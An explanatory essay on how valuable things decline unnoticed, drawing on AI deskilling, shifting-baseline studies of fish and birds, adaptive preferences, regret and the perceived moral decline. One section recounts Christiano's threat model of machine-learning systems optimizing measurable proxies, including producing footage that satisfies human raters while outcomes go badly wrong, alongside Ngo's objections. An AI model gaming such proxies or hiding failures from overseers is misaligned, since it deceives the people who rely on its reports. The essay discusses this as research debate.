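# Detecting losses of value that no one notices at the time

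## What an unnoticed loss is and why it can stay hidden

An unnoticed loss occurs when something valuable disappears and people do not recognize the loss at the time. The idea is older than computers, but generative AI, software that writes, explains, advises and programs on request, has given it new importance. People now give these systems a lot of work that they used to do themselves or ask of one another, mostly because the result comes faster or better. Some of what disappears as a result may be worthless, but some may be good in ways that nobody measures, and people might want it back if they understood that it was gone. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, said in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling, the decline of a skill once a tool takes over its exercise, "will be visible only in hindsight". If he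 is right, the practical question is how a society could notice such losses sooner.

### Four conditions

A change is an unnoticed loss if something valuable declines, no indicator in use records the decline, the people affected do not notice it, and they or those who come after them would regret it if they were well informed.

Suppose a family argues most Sundays about its own past, such as which summer the car broke down and who was driving. One person remembers the year, another corrects it, and a child hears the story for the fourth time and learns how to tell it. Then someone loads the family's photographs and messages into an AI assistant that answers such questions in two seconds, and the arguments stop. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the long-term effects of chatbots, passes on a warning that if people routinely ask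 a chatbot for dates, events and shared stories instead of piecing them together in conversation, the way groups keep and hand on their memories may change. Researchers have not yet demonstrated a decline, but the example makes the conditions for an unnoticed loss easy to see.

The family tells its stories together less often, and the children know them less well. No indicator gets worse. The dates are more accurate than before, and a satisfaction rating would go up. Nobody notices the change, because each answered question is a small convenience and each Sunday is much like the one before. It is less clear whether anyone would regret it. Twenty years later, the grandchildren may find that they own a complete archive but can't tell a single story from it, and they may mind that very much, or they may not.

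That uncertainty is why the definition includes regret. Without this condition, every change would count as a loss. The printing press put scribes and copyists out of work, but few people who know what scribes did wish the trade back. The definition also requires that no indicator records the decline and no one notices it. If a statistic had recorded it, or the people living through it had complained, the loss might be just as serious, but the difficulty would be getting someone to act. An outsider can check fairly easily whether an indicator exists and whether anybody is complaining. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the thing was valuable and whether informed people would regret losing it, which takes a judgement about value.

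### How a loss stays hidden

Such a loss can stay hidden for several different reasons. One is that the baseline, the past state against which people judge a change, may move. Each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal, so nobody sees the whole of a long decline.

A loss may also stay hidden when people track a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued that is harder to measure. The proxy may hold steady or improve while the valued thing declines. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells an example from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Foresters in eighteenth-century Germany came to treat the forest as a supply of timber. They planted timber trees at exact geometric intervals and left out the undergrowth, which meant losing fruits, nuts, game, mosses, birds and insects. Timber production, revenue and taxes rose, and the method became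 the world standard for the next century. But the missing leaf litter and plant life had fed the soil, and stands of a single crop were vulnerable to storms and disease. After several generations the damage showed. The forests began to die, and foresters had to bring in fertilizers and insecticides and reintroduce birds and insects artificially.

National statistics have a similar weakness. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect them to show an AI-driven transformation only after long lags, because statisticians must first update their classifications and even their concepts. They use the steam engine as an analogy. If input-output tables, which trace what each industry buys from the others, had existed when steam engines arrived, they would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory system. Detecting that would have required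 counting new factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, in British surveys from 2023 and 2024, roughly a fifth of the responding firms said they were using or testing AI, but the surveys did not ask in any detail what for. Such a gap is not by itself evidence of a loss, because it can also hide gains. Coyle and Poquiz estimate that about 97% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 paid nothing, and the accounts of household consumption do not explicitly show what those people got.

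The loss may also fall on other people or come years later. The people who planted the first straight rows of trees did not have to live with the exhausted soil. Denton and colleagues see the same problem in chatbot training, which relies heavily on ratings and side-by-side choices that users make in the moment. They call the resulting neglect of later effects "alignment myopia". A student who gets a good essay out of a chatbot is satisfied that day, and any loss of skill shows up later. Some losses never reach the user. General knowledge often accumulates as a by-product of people learning things for themselves, so people who learn less may also contribute less to what everyone shares. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this is speculation, but if it is right, no user's rating could reflect that loss, however thoughtful the rating.

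Sometimes people who lose something also stop wanting it. If someone then asks whether they lack anything, they sincerely answer no.

The people able to judge the good can also disappear. Records might correct for a moving baseline, but they do not solve this problem. A reader who never learned to build an argument can compare old essays with new ones and still not see that the old ones are better. People can lose the ability to judge through deskilling, or never gain it through what some call never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people would have learned it. Denton and colleagues point out that reviewing and correcting an AI system's output takes domain expertise and professional judgement, which long reliance on the system may weaken.

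The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Old records help when the baseline has moved, but not when no one ever recorded the good that was lost. A second, independent measure can show that a proxy is misleading. Studies need to run longer to detect delayed harms, and to include people other than the users to detect harms that fall on them. Losses are harder to detect when people's wants have adapted or the people who could have judged the loss are gone, because detection then relies on human judgement that has itself changed.

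### Optimization and what nobody measures

German foresters caused a loss of this kind without computers. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect that machine learning will make such losses worse.

Christiano begins by comparing two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants, has no such score to go by and has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. Christiano gives further pairs: improving a person's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and reducing the feeling of uncertainty versus increasing knowledge. People already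 find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous space of strategies for whatever scores best. Organizations with measurable goals then outcompete the rest and gain control of more of the world's resources. People will try to guide what happens by constructing proxies for what they care about, but Christiano expects the proxies to stop tracking those things over time.

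The result may not look like a disaster to the people living through it. In comments under the post (2019), Christiano supposed that developers could probably build systems that act to produce video footage that human raters find acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine by the time things had gone badly wrong. He was describing what would happen if people failed to align AI with their intentions, though his median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

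Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made the main objection about two years later, in the exchange under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He argued that systems with a detailed understanding of the world do not need to work by trial and error. Developers would train them to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then give them slower and vaguer tasks. People regularly do something similar when they follow verbal instructions in a new field and pick up its subtler aims along with the measurable ones. Ngo also doubted that easily measured goals win in competition. In his view, a company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims at sustainable growth, and a company that chases short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long term.

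Christiano answered that long-run growth and survival are easily measured too, so the sensible company is still pursuing a measurable goal. He thought it completely unclear whether a system that learns to pursue goals over longer periods will also learn to move from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones. He regarded how such training carries over as a wide-open empirical question.

More recent work supports part of his premise. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, present evidence that tests of AI systems focus heavily on abilities the systems have already mastered and largely leave out others, such as episodic memory, emotional intelligence and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They propose that current AI has uneven abilities because its training lacks a signal for brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour. This fits the idea that progress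 happens where there is something to measure. But Ngo's objection still stands, because this work does not show that a capable system would fail to serve an unmeasured good if told to.

Hidden losses can occur without anything close to the catastrophe Christiano describes, though. Institutions only have to favour what they can measure for long enough that an unmeasured good declines. The corrections Ngo has in mind work when neglect eventually hurts whoever was neglectful. German foresters neglected the soil and eventually found out, because their timber depended on it. A company whose product ends a family's Sunday arguments faces no comparable penalty, even if the family loses something valuable.

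### Regret as evidence

If the indicators fail, one can still ask people whether they feel retrospective regret, meaning that they now judge a past change or choice to have been a mistake. Their answers can mislead, because people can regret a change when little of value was lost and can fail to regret one when something valuable was. Regret looks like a good test on the view R. Jay Wallace holds in *Replies*, that to value something is, among other things, to be disposed to sadness or distress at its damage or destruction.

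Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (online edition 2016) starts from the fable of the fox who declares grapes sour because he is convinced that he cannot have them. Elster calls preferences that form in this way adaptive. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would find no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he does not want them. But it is difficult to justify keeping them from him by pointing to a preference that formed in this way. Elster also proposed a partial check. If a person wants to do something, and is free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. A clerk may be truthful in saying that she does not miss drafting her own letters, but she has not passed this check if the pace of her office now rules it out.

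People who have never had something may not report lacking it. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes a survey that the economist Amartya Sen has used to make this point. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute asked people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6% ranked it as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows tended to be a particularly deprived group in health and nutrition. Someone who had only the survey answers would have concluded that the men needed doctors more. They would have needed independent knowledge of how the widows lived to recognize that so few complaints didn't mean good health.

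Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme brought them information, they had apparently felt no anger about this, having known no other way of living. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They would not have chosen to go back. A survey taken a few years earlier would have found no discontent.

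Adapted preferences are not always suspect. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and gave the idea up, as short people give up on professional basketball. Both cases fit the fox's pattern, and people are usually better off for giving up such goals. Nussbaum argues that to distinguish these cases from the village women's resignation, Elster needs an account of which goods people have a right to, which he does not supply. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) looks for the difference in the person's own appraisal of the preference and finds many adaptive preferences fully rational. That seems right for the singer, but it helps less with the widows, because their appraisal of their own condition was itself in doubt.

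In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) raises a difficulty that does not depend on deprivation. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it and says that nobody can understand its value beforehand. They may be right, or the bite may have changed what they want. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they most care about. People who have had the experience know what it is like but judge it by their new preferences, while people who have not had it still hold their old preferences and do not know what they are judging.

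Critics reply that the ignorance is rarely total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind's view that a good imagination can work up to it step by step. Paul answers Harman that such a person may already have had the transforming experience. The encyclopedia's account of love is closer to what happens with a new tool. No single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet after some decades people have a bond they could not have imagined at the start. Most people take up software in the same way, without a single moment of decision, so they have no clear earlier self to consult. Gradual adoption also means that, for a while, some people have worked both ways and can still switch between them, which makes them better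 witnesses than Paul's vampires.

Even a witness who sees the loss clearly may be unable to regret it. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) observes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, builds a theory on cases like this. He defines all-in regret as a preference that the past had gone differently, of a kind that would commit a person to changing it if they could. A young woman who unwisely decides to conceive a child, and then loves the child, cannot regret the decision in this sense, because her attachment commits her to affirming whatever was necessary for the child to exist. Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic" and extends it to the possibility that people's present loves commit them to affirming historical atrocities. He insists that none of this justifies anything after the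 fact, so the woman's decision remains wrong even though she cannot wish it undone.

If the argument extends to a whole society, people whose work, friendships and marriages grew up after some change will hardly wish the change away, whatever it destroyed. The older the change, the more of their attachments depend on it, so all-in regret may become rarer just as evidence of long-run harm improves. This applies only to what the attachment required. A man can love his job and still regret that he never learned to do it unaided, if he could have had both. People can also judge that something was wrong even when they can't regret it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The View from Here* quotes Wallace on being "unable to regret actions of ours that were unjustifiable at the time", and explains that a person in this position can still believe the action was unjustified. Asking people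 in a survey whether they wish a change had never happened will therefore miss losses that turn up when they are asked what was good before and is now gone.

Expressed regret needs checking too. Nussbaum remarks of the widowers near Calcutta that privileged people get used to care and pampering, and may feel unusually discontented once the person who provided it has died. Some of that 45.6% may reflect the loss of a wife's services more than the widowers' health. Professionals who mourn a skill may partly be mourning the status that came with it. Users who say they regret time spent on an app, or advice taken from a chatbot, may or may not have lost anything of value.

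Much therefore depends on what "well informed" means. To be well informed, people must know what things were like before and who has been made worse off. They must also have experienced both ways of doing things, or heard from people who have, and be free enough to choose that their contentment is more than resignation. Nussbaum argues that even this is not enough. She examines economists and philosophers who wanted to keep people's preferences as the standard but correct them first. John Harsanyi had to exclude malicious and sadistic preferences. Richard Brandt wanted to discount desires that early deprivation had exaggerated, but he could not say when a desire for money or love is exaggerated without a view of how much of either is proper. Nussbaum concludes that adding information and correcting logic helps only up to a point, and that going further requires value judgements, whether or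 not anyone admits to making them.

A claim of unnoticed loss therefore has to name the good it relies on, so that others can dispute it. Nussbaum expects a reasoned list of central goods to agree considerably with what informed people want, and the village women's case supports her. Few people would dispute that clean water is a good, and the women didn't once they had the choice. Sunday stories are a harder case. To be well informed about them, the family would need some weeks without the assistant, a relative who remembers how the telling used to go, and the grandchildren's opinion as well as the parents'. They would also have to decide whether telling their own past to one another is worth the trouble, which they can't settle by consulting an archive. While they are unsure, they have some reason to keep the habit going, because a story that nobody can tell any longer is hard to recover.

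## Fish stocks and village birds: baselines that move with the decline

Researchers have studied unnoticed losses most closely in wild animals, because people can count animals. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed in a one-page essay that each generation in his profession takes the fish stocks that existed when its members began their careers as the baseline for judging later changes. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and this lower level becomes the new baseline. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. According to *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Jones, 2021), he expected it to lead the profession to use unsuitable reference points and gradually accept the loss of species.

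This can happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose three scientists study a fish stock one after another, and during each career the stock falls by 20% of its size at the start of that career. Each scientist correctly reports a 20% fall, but none reports the total loss, which is about half of the original stock.

Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. One example came from a colleague's grandfather, who remembered that in the 1920s bluefin tuna were a nuisance because they got tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Fisheries science had no accepted way of using such a remark. Pauly thought it was as factual as a temperature reading, and it was evidence that tuna had once lived in waters they no longer occupied.

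In the same year, the psychologists Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman described something similar in a study of inner-city children's awareness of environmental decline. Jones reports that they found more tolerance of degraded surroundings than they had expected. Kahn calls this environmental generational amnesia, meaning that children take the nature they grow up with as normal, however damaged it already is. The study is suggestive, but it compared the children with the expectations of adult researchers, who differed from the children in much more than age.

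### Measuring fish in old photographs

An anecdote can show that tuna once swam in the Kattegat, but not how many. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan got numbers from a source no more scientific than an anecdote, a set of dockside photographs from Key West.

Large charter boats there take up to 75 passengers on day trips to the reefs. When a boat came in, the day's biggest fish went up on a display board, the passenger with the largest usually won a small pool of money, and people posed beside their catch. One professional photographer took pictures of two companies' catches from 1956 to 1985, and archives kept them. In 2007 McClenachan photographed the same companies' catches in the same way. Because the boards had not changed size, McClenachan could measure each fish against its board to get its length, then use standard formulas to convert length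 into weight.

The pictures yielded 1,275 fish. The average trophy weighed an estimated 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007, a fall of 88%. In the early photographs, large groupers made up a quarter of the fish on the boards and two-thirds of their weight, and the sharks averaged nearly two metres long. In 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, most of them shorter than 40 cm. Sharks had become smaller, but most other kinds of fish had not. The big species had mostly disappeared from the boards, and small fish like those once piled underneath now hung in their place.

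Some of this decline reflects the law. Regulators banned catching the two largest groupers in the 1990s, so those fish could not appear in the 2007 catch whatever their numbers. But the decline remained significant when McClenachan excluded all the species that anglers may no longer catch. Commercial fishing had also changed the reef before the 1950s. Boats had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and had fished for large groupers since at least the 1880s. A rebuilt baseline goes back only as far as the oldest usable record, which here began well into the decline.

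Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the half-century, and from 1982 to 2006 neither the number of trips nor the number of passengers per trip changed significantly. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among the anglers, who kept paying the same price for much smaller fish. That may be right, but some of them were probably paying for a day at sea, and no one asked them what they considered a big fish. The photographs are much stronger evidence of the loss than of people's failure to notice it.

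### Forgetting, or never having seen

Other researchers did ask, interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. When asked which species and fishing grounds had once been plentiful and were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many species and four times as many grounds as the youngest. Jones objects to treating this as clear evidence of a moving baseline, because the interviewers did not statistically compare the answers with biological data, so the result mainly shows that older fishers had experienced more. A 25-year-old fisher who names few depleted species may remember accurately but have seen few decline.

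Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) guard against such mistakes by setting two conditions for claiming that a baseline has shifted. There must have been a real change, and people's perceptions of change must be consistent with the biological data. The first condition excludes people who remember a decline that never happened, as many may do when they say morals have worsened. The second requires researchers to have counts from the same place and period as the memories.

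If both conditions hold, the pattern of answers shows which kind of forgetting has occurred. In generational amnesia, people of all ages describe the present about equally well, but younger or less experienced people know less about how things used to be. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change believe, regardless of their age, that things were always as they are now. Papworth and colleagues distinguish both from change blindness, in which people never noticed the change.

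If the amnesia is generational, a younger person can learn about the past by asking an older one, but if it is personal, only a record made at the time will help.

Papworth and colleagues tested their scheme on 50 residents of Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire, by comparing the villagers' beliefs about local birds with bird population data. They found signs of both kinds of amnesia. Jones notes that the study covered a small area and had only a short run of biological data, which limited its statistical power. With 50 people, the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of how common either kind of amnesia is.

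In *Shifting Gears for the Use of the Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Guerrero-Gatica, Aliste and Simonetti (2019) found 152 publications on the subject, of which 48 added new data and only eight had both biological measurements and people's perceptions. When they pooled those eight, the decline people perceived was statistically significant, but the decline scientists measured was not. They think the most likely explanation is that some of the studies asked people about certain species and then measured a different or wider set. If so, the anglers and hunters surveyed may have been right about the animals they knew.

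### Ten birds in southeast England

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, repeated the Yorkshire test with more people and better records. They recruited 330 people in southeast England for an online questionnaire about ten bird species, most of them familiar garden birds. Participants ranked the species they recognized from most to least common, first for 2018 and then as they remembered them from when they were 18. They also judged whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same.

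The researchers took the other half of the comparison from national bird surveys going back to 1966. For each participant, they worked out how common the same birds had been in that person's county, both recently and in the year the person turned 18. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

Older and younger people described the present about equally well. But older people's rankings for when they were 18 agreed better with the surveys, even though they had to think back further and had lived through more change. Agreement rose by 0.007 for each year of age, or nearly 0.3 over a forty-year age gap. Jones and colleagues conclude that this is generational amnesia.

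Two details weaken that conclusion. Older participants were no better than younger ones at judging whether each species had risen or fallen. And the questionnaire asked everyone about the year they were eighteen, so a 22-year-old described 2014 and was not asked about the 1970s. The result therefore shows that younger people were worse at recalling a fairly recent past. It is only indirect evidence of generational amnesia in Pauly's sense, which concerns the time before a person started looking.

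Personal amnesia was rare. Among 199 people who had lived in the region at both times and had experienced real change, 37 gave the same ranking for past and present. Only four of those 37 (2% of the 199) described the present perfectly and projected it onto the past, which the researchers took as the sign of personal amnesia. All four were 40 or younger. Jones suggests that personal amnesia may affect individuals more than whole communities.

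The study also tested whether a shifted baseline affects what people want to protect. Isabella Tree's book *Wilding* gives a possible example from the Knepp estate in Sussex, where the owners let farmland go wild. The oldest local people welcomed a landscape like the one of their youth, while younger people were more critical of losing the farmland they had grown up with. Jones treats this only as an illustration. For evidence, Jones asked the questionnaire's participants to score each bird from 0 to 5 for how much conservation attention it needed.

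Three of the ten species had declined badly in England since the 1960s or 1970s: the tree pipit by 86%, the cuckoo by 77% and the house sparrow by 70%. Jones and colleagues report in their abstract that older people saw a greater need for action on three declining species, but their detailed results show this for only two. With each additional year of age, the odds of giving a higher score rose by 3.6% for the house sparrow and 3.1% for the tree pipit. Age made no significant difference for the cuckoo, which got the highest average score of the three.

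Older people also gave higher scores to the blue tit and the goldfinch, both of which had increased, so part of the age effect may be a general concern for birds among older people, unrelated to what they remember. A more direct test is whether people who knew about a decline wanted more done about it. They did for the tree pipit, where participants who thought numbers were stable had 85% lower odds of giving a higher score than those who knew numbers were falling. But this result only just reached statistical significance, and perceived trend made no significant difference for the sparrow or the cuckoo. The study therefore offers only limited support for the idea that people who do not know about a loss are less willing to act on it.

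The best predictor of an accurate picture of the present was how many of the ten species a person could recognize. People who recognized more of them also reported having learned more from personal experience and from books, which can provide a baseline from before the reader was born.

### Reserve managers who agreed with each other

Pauly was worried about professionals, but the evidence for a shifting baseline is much weaker among them. Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 staff and volunteers who manage or monitor birds on English nature reserves. The main analysis used 18 pairs of people, with both members of each pair from the same reserve. The more experienced members had first visited their reserve 26 years earlier on average, and the less experienced members 7 years earlier.

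For each of six species, everyone was asked how many breeding pairs live on the reserve now, how many it could hold if it were managed only for that species, and what would be a good target given the reserve's other purposes. Nationally, skylarks had declined by 63%, marsh tits by 76% and nightingales by 93%, while blackcaps, nuthatches and buzzards had increased. If baselines had shifted, newer people should have given lower maximums and targets for the declining birds.

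The two groups did not differ significantly for any species on any of the three questions. The only sign of an effect was that more experienced people gave the nuthatch, a bird that was doing well, a higher priority for conservation, perhaps because they remembered when it was scarcer.

With only 18 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Jones and her co-authors calculated that confirming the differences they saw in the maximums for the three declining species would take roughly 185 to 225 pairs, and they estimated that England has only about 250 such pairs. They concluded that any shift is too small to matter much in practice. That follows if the differences among the 18 pairs are typical, but so small a sample measures them imprecisely. Other work supports their conclusion, though. Among 54 coral reef experts in Florida, neither age nor experience affected what they took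 as the baseline, and only 17% said they relied on their own perceptions more than on other sources of data.

Jones suggests that colleagues agree because they train together, talk about the past and use the same written records. A warden who started in 2015, for example, can look up how many nightingales sang in 1985. If Jones is right, the managers are better seen as an example of Pauly's remedy at work than as an exception to his theory.

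However, two people can also agree because they share a mistaken baseline. The study cannot rule this out, because it compared colleagues with each other and not with old counts from their reserve. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) describes an institution that worked from a short baseline. The Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century, but in 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, based its restoration objectives for the area on data from the previous ten years. The objectives left out the recovery of fish communities.

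The researchers who studied the Dogger Bank found no difference between older and younger managers, which suggests change blindness, so Jones and her co-authors would not call this a shifting baseline. But the practical result was what Pauly feared, and a survey comparing age groups could not have detected it. When everyone in an organization works from the same recent data, the newest and longest-serving members will give the same answer, and both can be wrong about what used to be there.

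### How common the pattern is

The broadest evidence comes from Soga and Gaston (2024), *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*. They collected 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience perceive the environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference in one direction or the other. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of those 64 (86%), including 22 of 23 for fish and other depleted resources and 24 of 31 for climate.

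The size of the gap varied widely. In Alaska, the share of people who thought their water had deteriorated was more than 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference. Soga and Gaston could not calculate an average because the studies measured different things. They counted the direction of each result whether or not it was statistically significant, and they suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no age effect never published.

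About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in primary industries, so the review does not contradict the findings on reserve managers. Baselines may well move for people who learn about a place mainly by working in it, but not for people whose job includes reading old surveys.

The Gulf of California problem also affects Soga and Gaston's review, on a larger scale. They included studies that asked people what a normal environment is like and studies that asked how much the environment had changed. In the second kind, older people should report more change even if nobody has forgotten anything, because they have lived through more of it. Most of the studies also lacked precise information about past conditions, so Soga and Gaston could not measure how often older people remember the past as better than it was. They doubt that this matters much, since nearly all the studies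 took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Every study questioned its participants only once, and no one has yet followed a population for decades to see whether its idea of normal falls.

Together, these studies make it likely that younger people often start from a lower baseline than their elders. They provide much weaker evidence that people forget what they have seen, or that a lower baseline makes them less willing to act.

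### Where nobody counted

Researchers could detect these losses because they had records that did not depend on anyone's memory. The bird surveys were made for that purpose. The Key West photographs were taken as souvenirs and as advertising for the boats, but they happened to include a board of known height. It also helped that what the researchers measured stayed the same, since a kilogram of grouper was the same quantity in 1957 as in 2007.

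When old records are missing, ecologists can sometimes use a different place as the baseline instead of an earlier time. McClenachan cites surveys of the Line Islands in the Pacific, where top predators account for 85% of the total weight of fish on remote, well-protected reefs and 19% on more heavily fished ones. The remote reefs suggest what the fished reefs may once have been like, as long as fishing is the main difference between them.

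Much of what generative AI may displace has no such record. No one recorded how often families argued about their own past, or how much a new clerk learned from drafting letters for someone else to correct. One person Jones interviewed on the reserves gave a reason for gaps of this kind: "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded." Researchers can go back to the letters, drafts and recordings that survive by accident, as the photographs did. But these show what people produced, which is only a proxy for what they could do unaided or what they gained from the effort. Two readers may also disagree about whether a letter from 2010 is better than one from 2026, and neither letter contains a fixed measure like the display board. Comparison groups will become harder to find as the tools spread.

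The other resource is people who remember working without the tools. If personal amnesia is as rare among them as it was in southeast England, they should still be able to describe what they used to do decades later, when asked. That may be too optimistic, because the participants in the bird study cared enough about nature to spend up to twenty minutes answering questions about it, and people probably remember less about habits they never thought about. Pauly's advice to collect anecdotes is most useful early, while many people can still give them. Regular tests of human skills are also most useful if they start early, because they can only establish a baseline from the day they begin. A baseline set now would already be somewhat late, but so was the 1950s baseline in Key West, and without it McClenachan would have had nothing to compare with the fish of 2007.

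## Perceived moral decline: a loss that people report but data do not show

Older people's memories of garden birds were useful because researchers could check them against counts. No one has checked most memories of the past this way, and some very common ones are probably wrong. People all over the world say that others used to be kinder and more honest. Such a decline would be an enormous loss, but if it didn't happen, then anyone who relies on testimony to find hidden losses will also find false ones.

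### The same complaint for seventy years

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, searched the archives of the main polling organizations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. By morality they meant everyday conduct, such as honesty, kindness and respect. They found 177 questions that pollsters had asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. The same was true of 86% of the 58 questions asked in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007.

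The respondents reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, and they did not think everything had got worse, since 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. In new surveys in 2020, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2000, 2010 and 2020, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.91, 4.76 and 4.39. Older participants reported a larger total decline over their lifetimes than younger ones did, but the decline they reported per year was the same.

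All these questions rely on people's memory of the past, so Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for questions about the present alone that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. For example, pollsters asked people whether others had treated them with respect all day yesterday, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in line during the past year. If kindness had been falling for decades, the answers should have become worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 such questions, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers. In samples totaling 7.4 million people from other countries, it explained less than 0.2%.

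On his blog, Experimental History, Mastroianni cites a Gallup survey in which people rated current morality about the same every year, even though about 70% of them said each year that it was getting worse.

He also describes a check that uses behaviour instead of opinion. A team led by Mingliang Yuan collected results from decades of laboratory games in which strangers can either cooperate or act selfishly. Between 1956 and 2017, cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points. Mastroianni and Gilbert offered people a bonus for guessing the change correctly, and on average they guessed that cooperation had fallen by 10 points.

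### How fading memories can look like decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of moral decline by combining two known biases. The media report plenty of bad news about other people, and people pay more attention to it than to good news. People are also more likely to forget bad events, or misremember them as good, and bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones.

As an invented example, suppose a woman hears about 10 kind acts and 16 cruel ones by strangers every year. Twenty years later, 9 of a year's kind acts still affect her, but only 8 of the cruel ones. This year therefore looks bad to her, with 16 cruel acts to 10 kind ones, while the year she remembers looks slightly good, with 9 kind acts to 8 cruel ones. She will see this decline whether she is 40 or 70, even though strangers' behavior has not changed.

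The explanation leads to two testable predictions. First, the woman's friends should seem to her to have become a little kinder. Among them she may see 20 kind acts a year and only 2 unkind ones. If these memories fade at the same rates, she will remember 18 kind acts and 1 unkind one from the earlier year. Kind acts then outnumber unkind ones by 18 this year and by 17 in the year she remembers. Second, she should see no decline during the years before her birth, because she has no memories of them.

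Mastroianni and Gilbert tested the first prediction on 283 people. They said that people in general had become worse since 2005, but that the people they had known throughout that time had become better. This contrast is somewhat uncertain, because the perceived decline among people in general was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded, most of whom had failed attention checks.

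For the second prediction, 387 people rated five points in time. The average ratings were 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for when the participant was 20, and 5.13 for the year of birth. Ratings for earlier times were nearly flat, at 5.14 for twenty years before birth and 5.05 for forty. Participants therefore thought the decline had started at about the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a replication with 533 people that found the same pattern. The replicators noted that they had not tested whether the belief in decline is false. Mastroianni and Gilbert present their mechanism only as a good candidate for the cause of the belief.

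### Has nothing really declined?

The claim that morality has not declined depends on mostly short survey series. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, found only one American series that went back to the 1960s and three that went back to the 1970s. Most covered roughly 2000 to 2015, and people who miss a more moral past seldom mean the year 2000. In the series from the 1960s, respondents said whether they would be afraid to walk alone at night near their home. The share who said yes rose only from 34% to 37%, although the violent crime rate had risen to about two and a half times its earlier level. Alexander suggests that many people had moved to the suburbs, where they felt as safe as they once had in the city.

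One of the series from the 1970s does show a decline. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was 34% again in a 2023–24 poll. Alexander noticed that Mastroianni and Gilbert's method treats this change as negligible, and suspected that "variance explained" makes large changes look small. The arithmetic supports him. A steady fall of 12 points has a variance of 0.12²/12, or 0.0012. Yes-or-no answers that average 40% "yes" have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, because people disagree so much within any one year. The year therefore explains only about 0.5% of the variance, even though the fall is equivalent to about one American in eight changing their answer. So a figure below 1% doesn't rule out a decline that most people would consider serious.

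The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Respondents are giving their opinion of other people, so steady bad news could lower reported trust even if no one behaved worse. Cooperation in the laboratory games rose over much of the same period.

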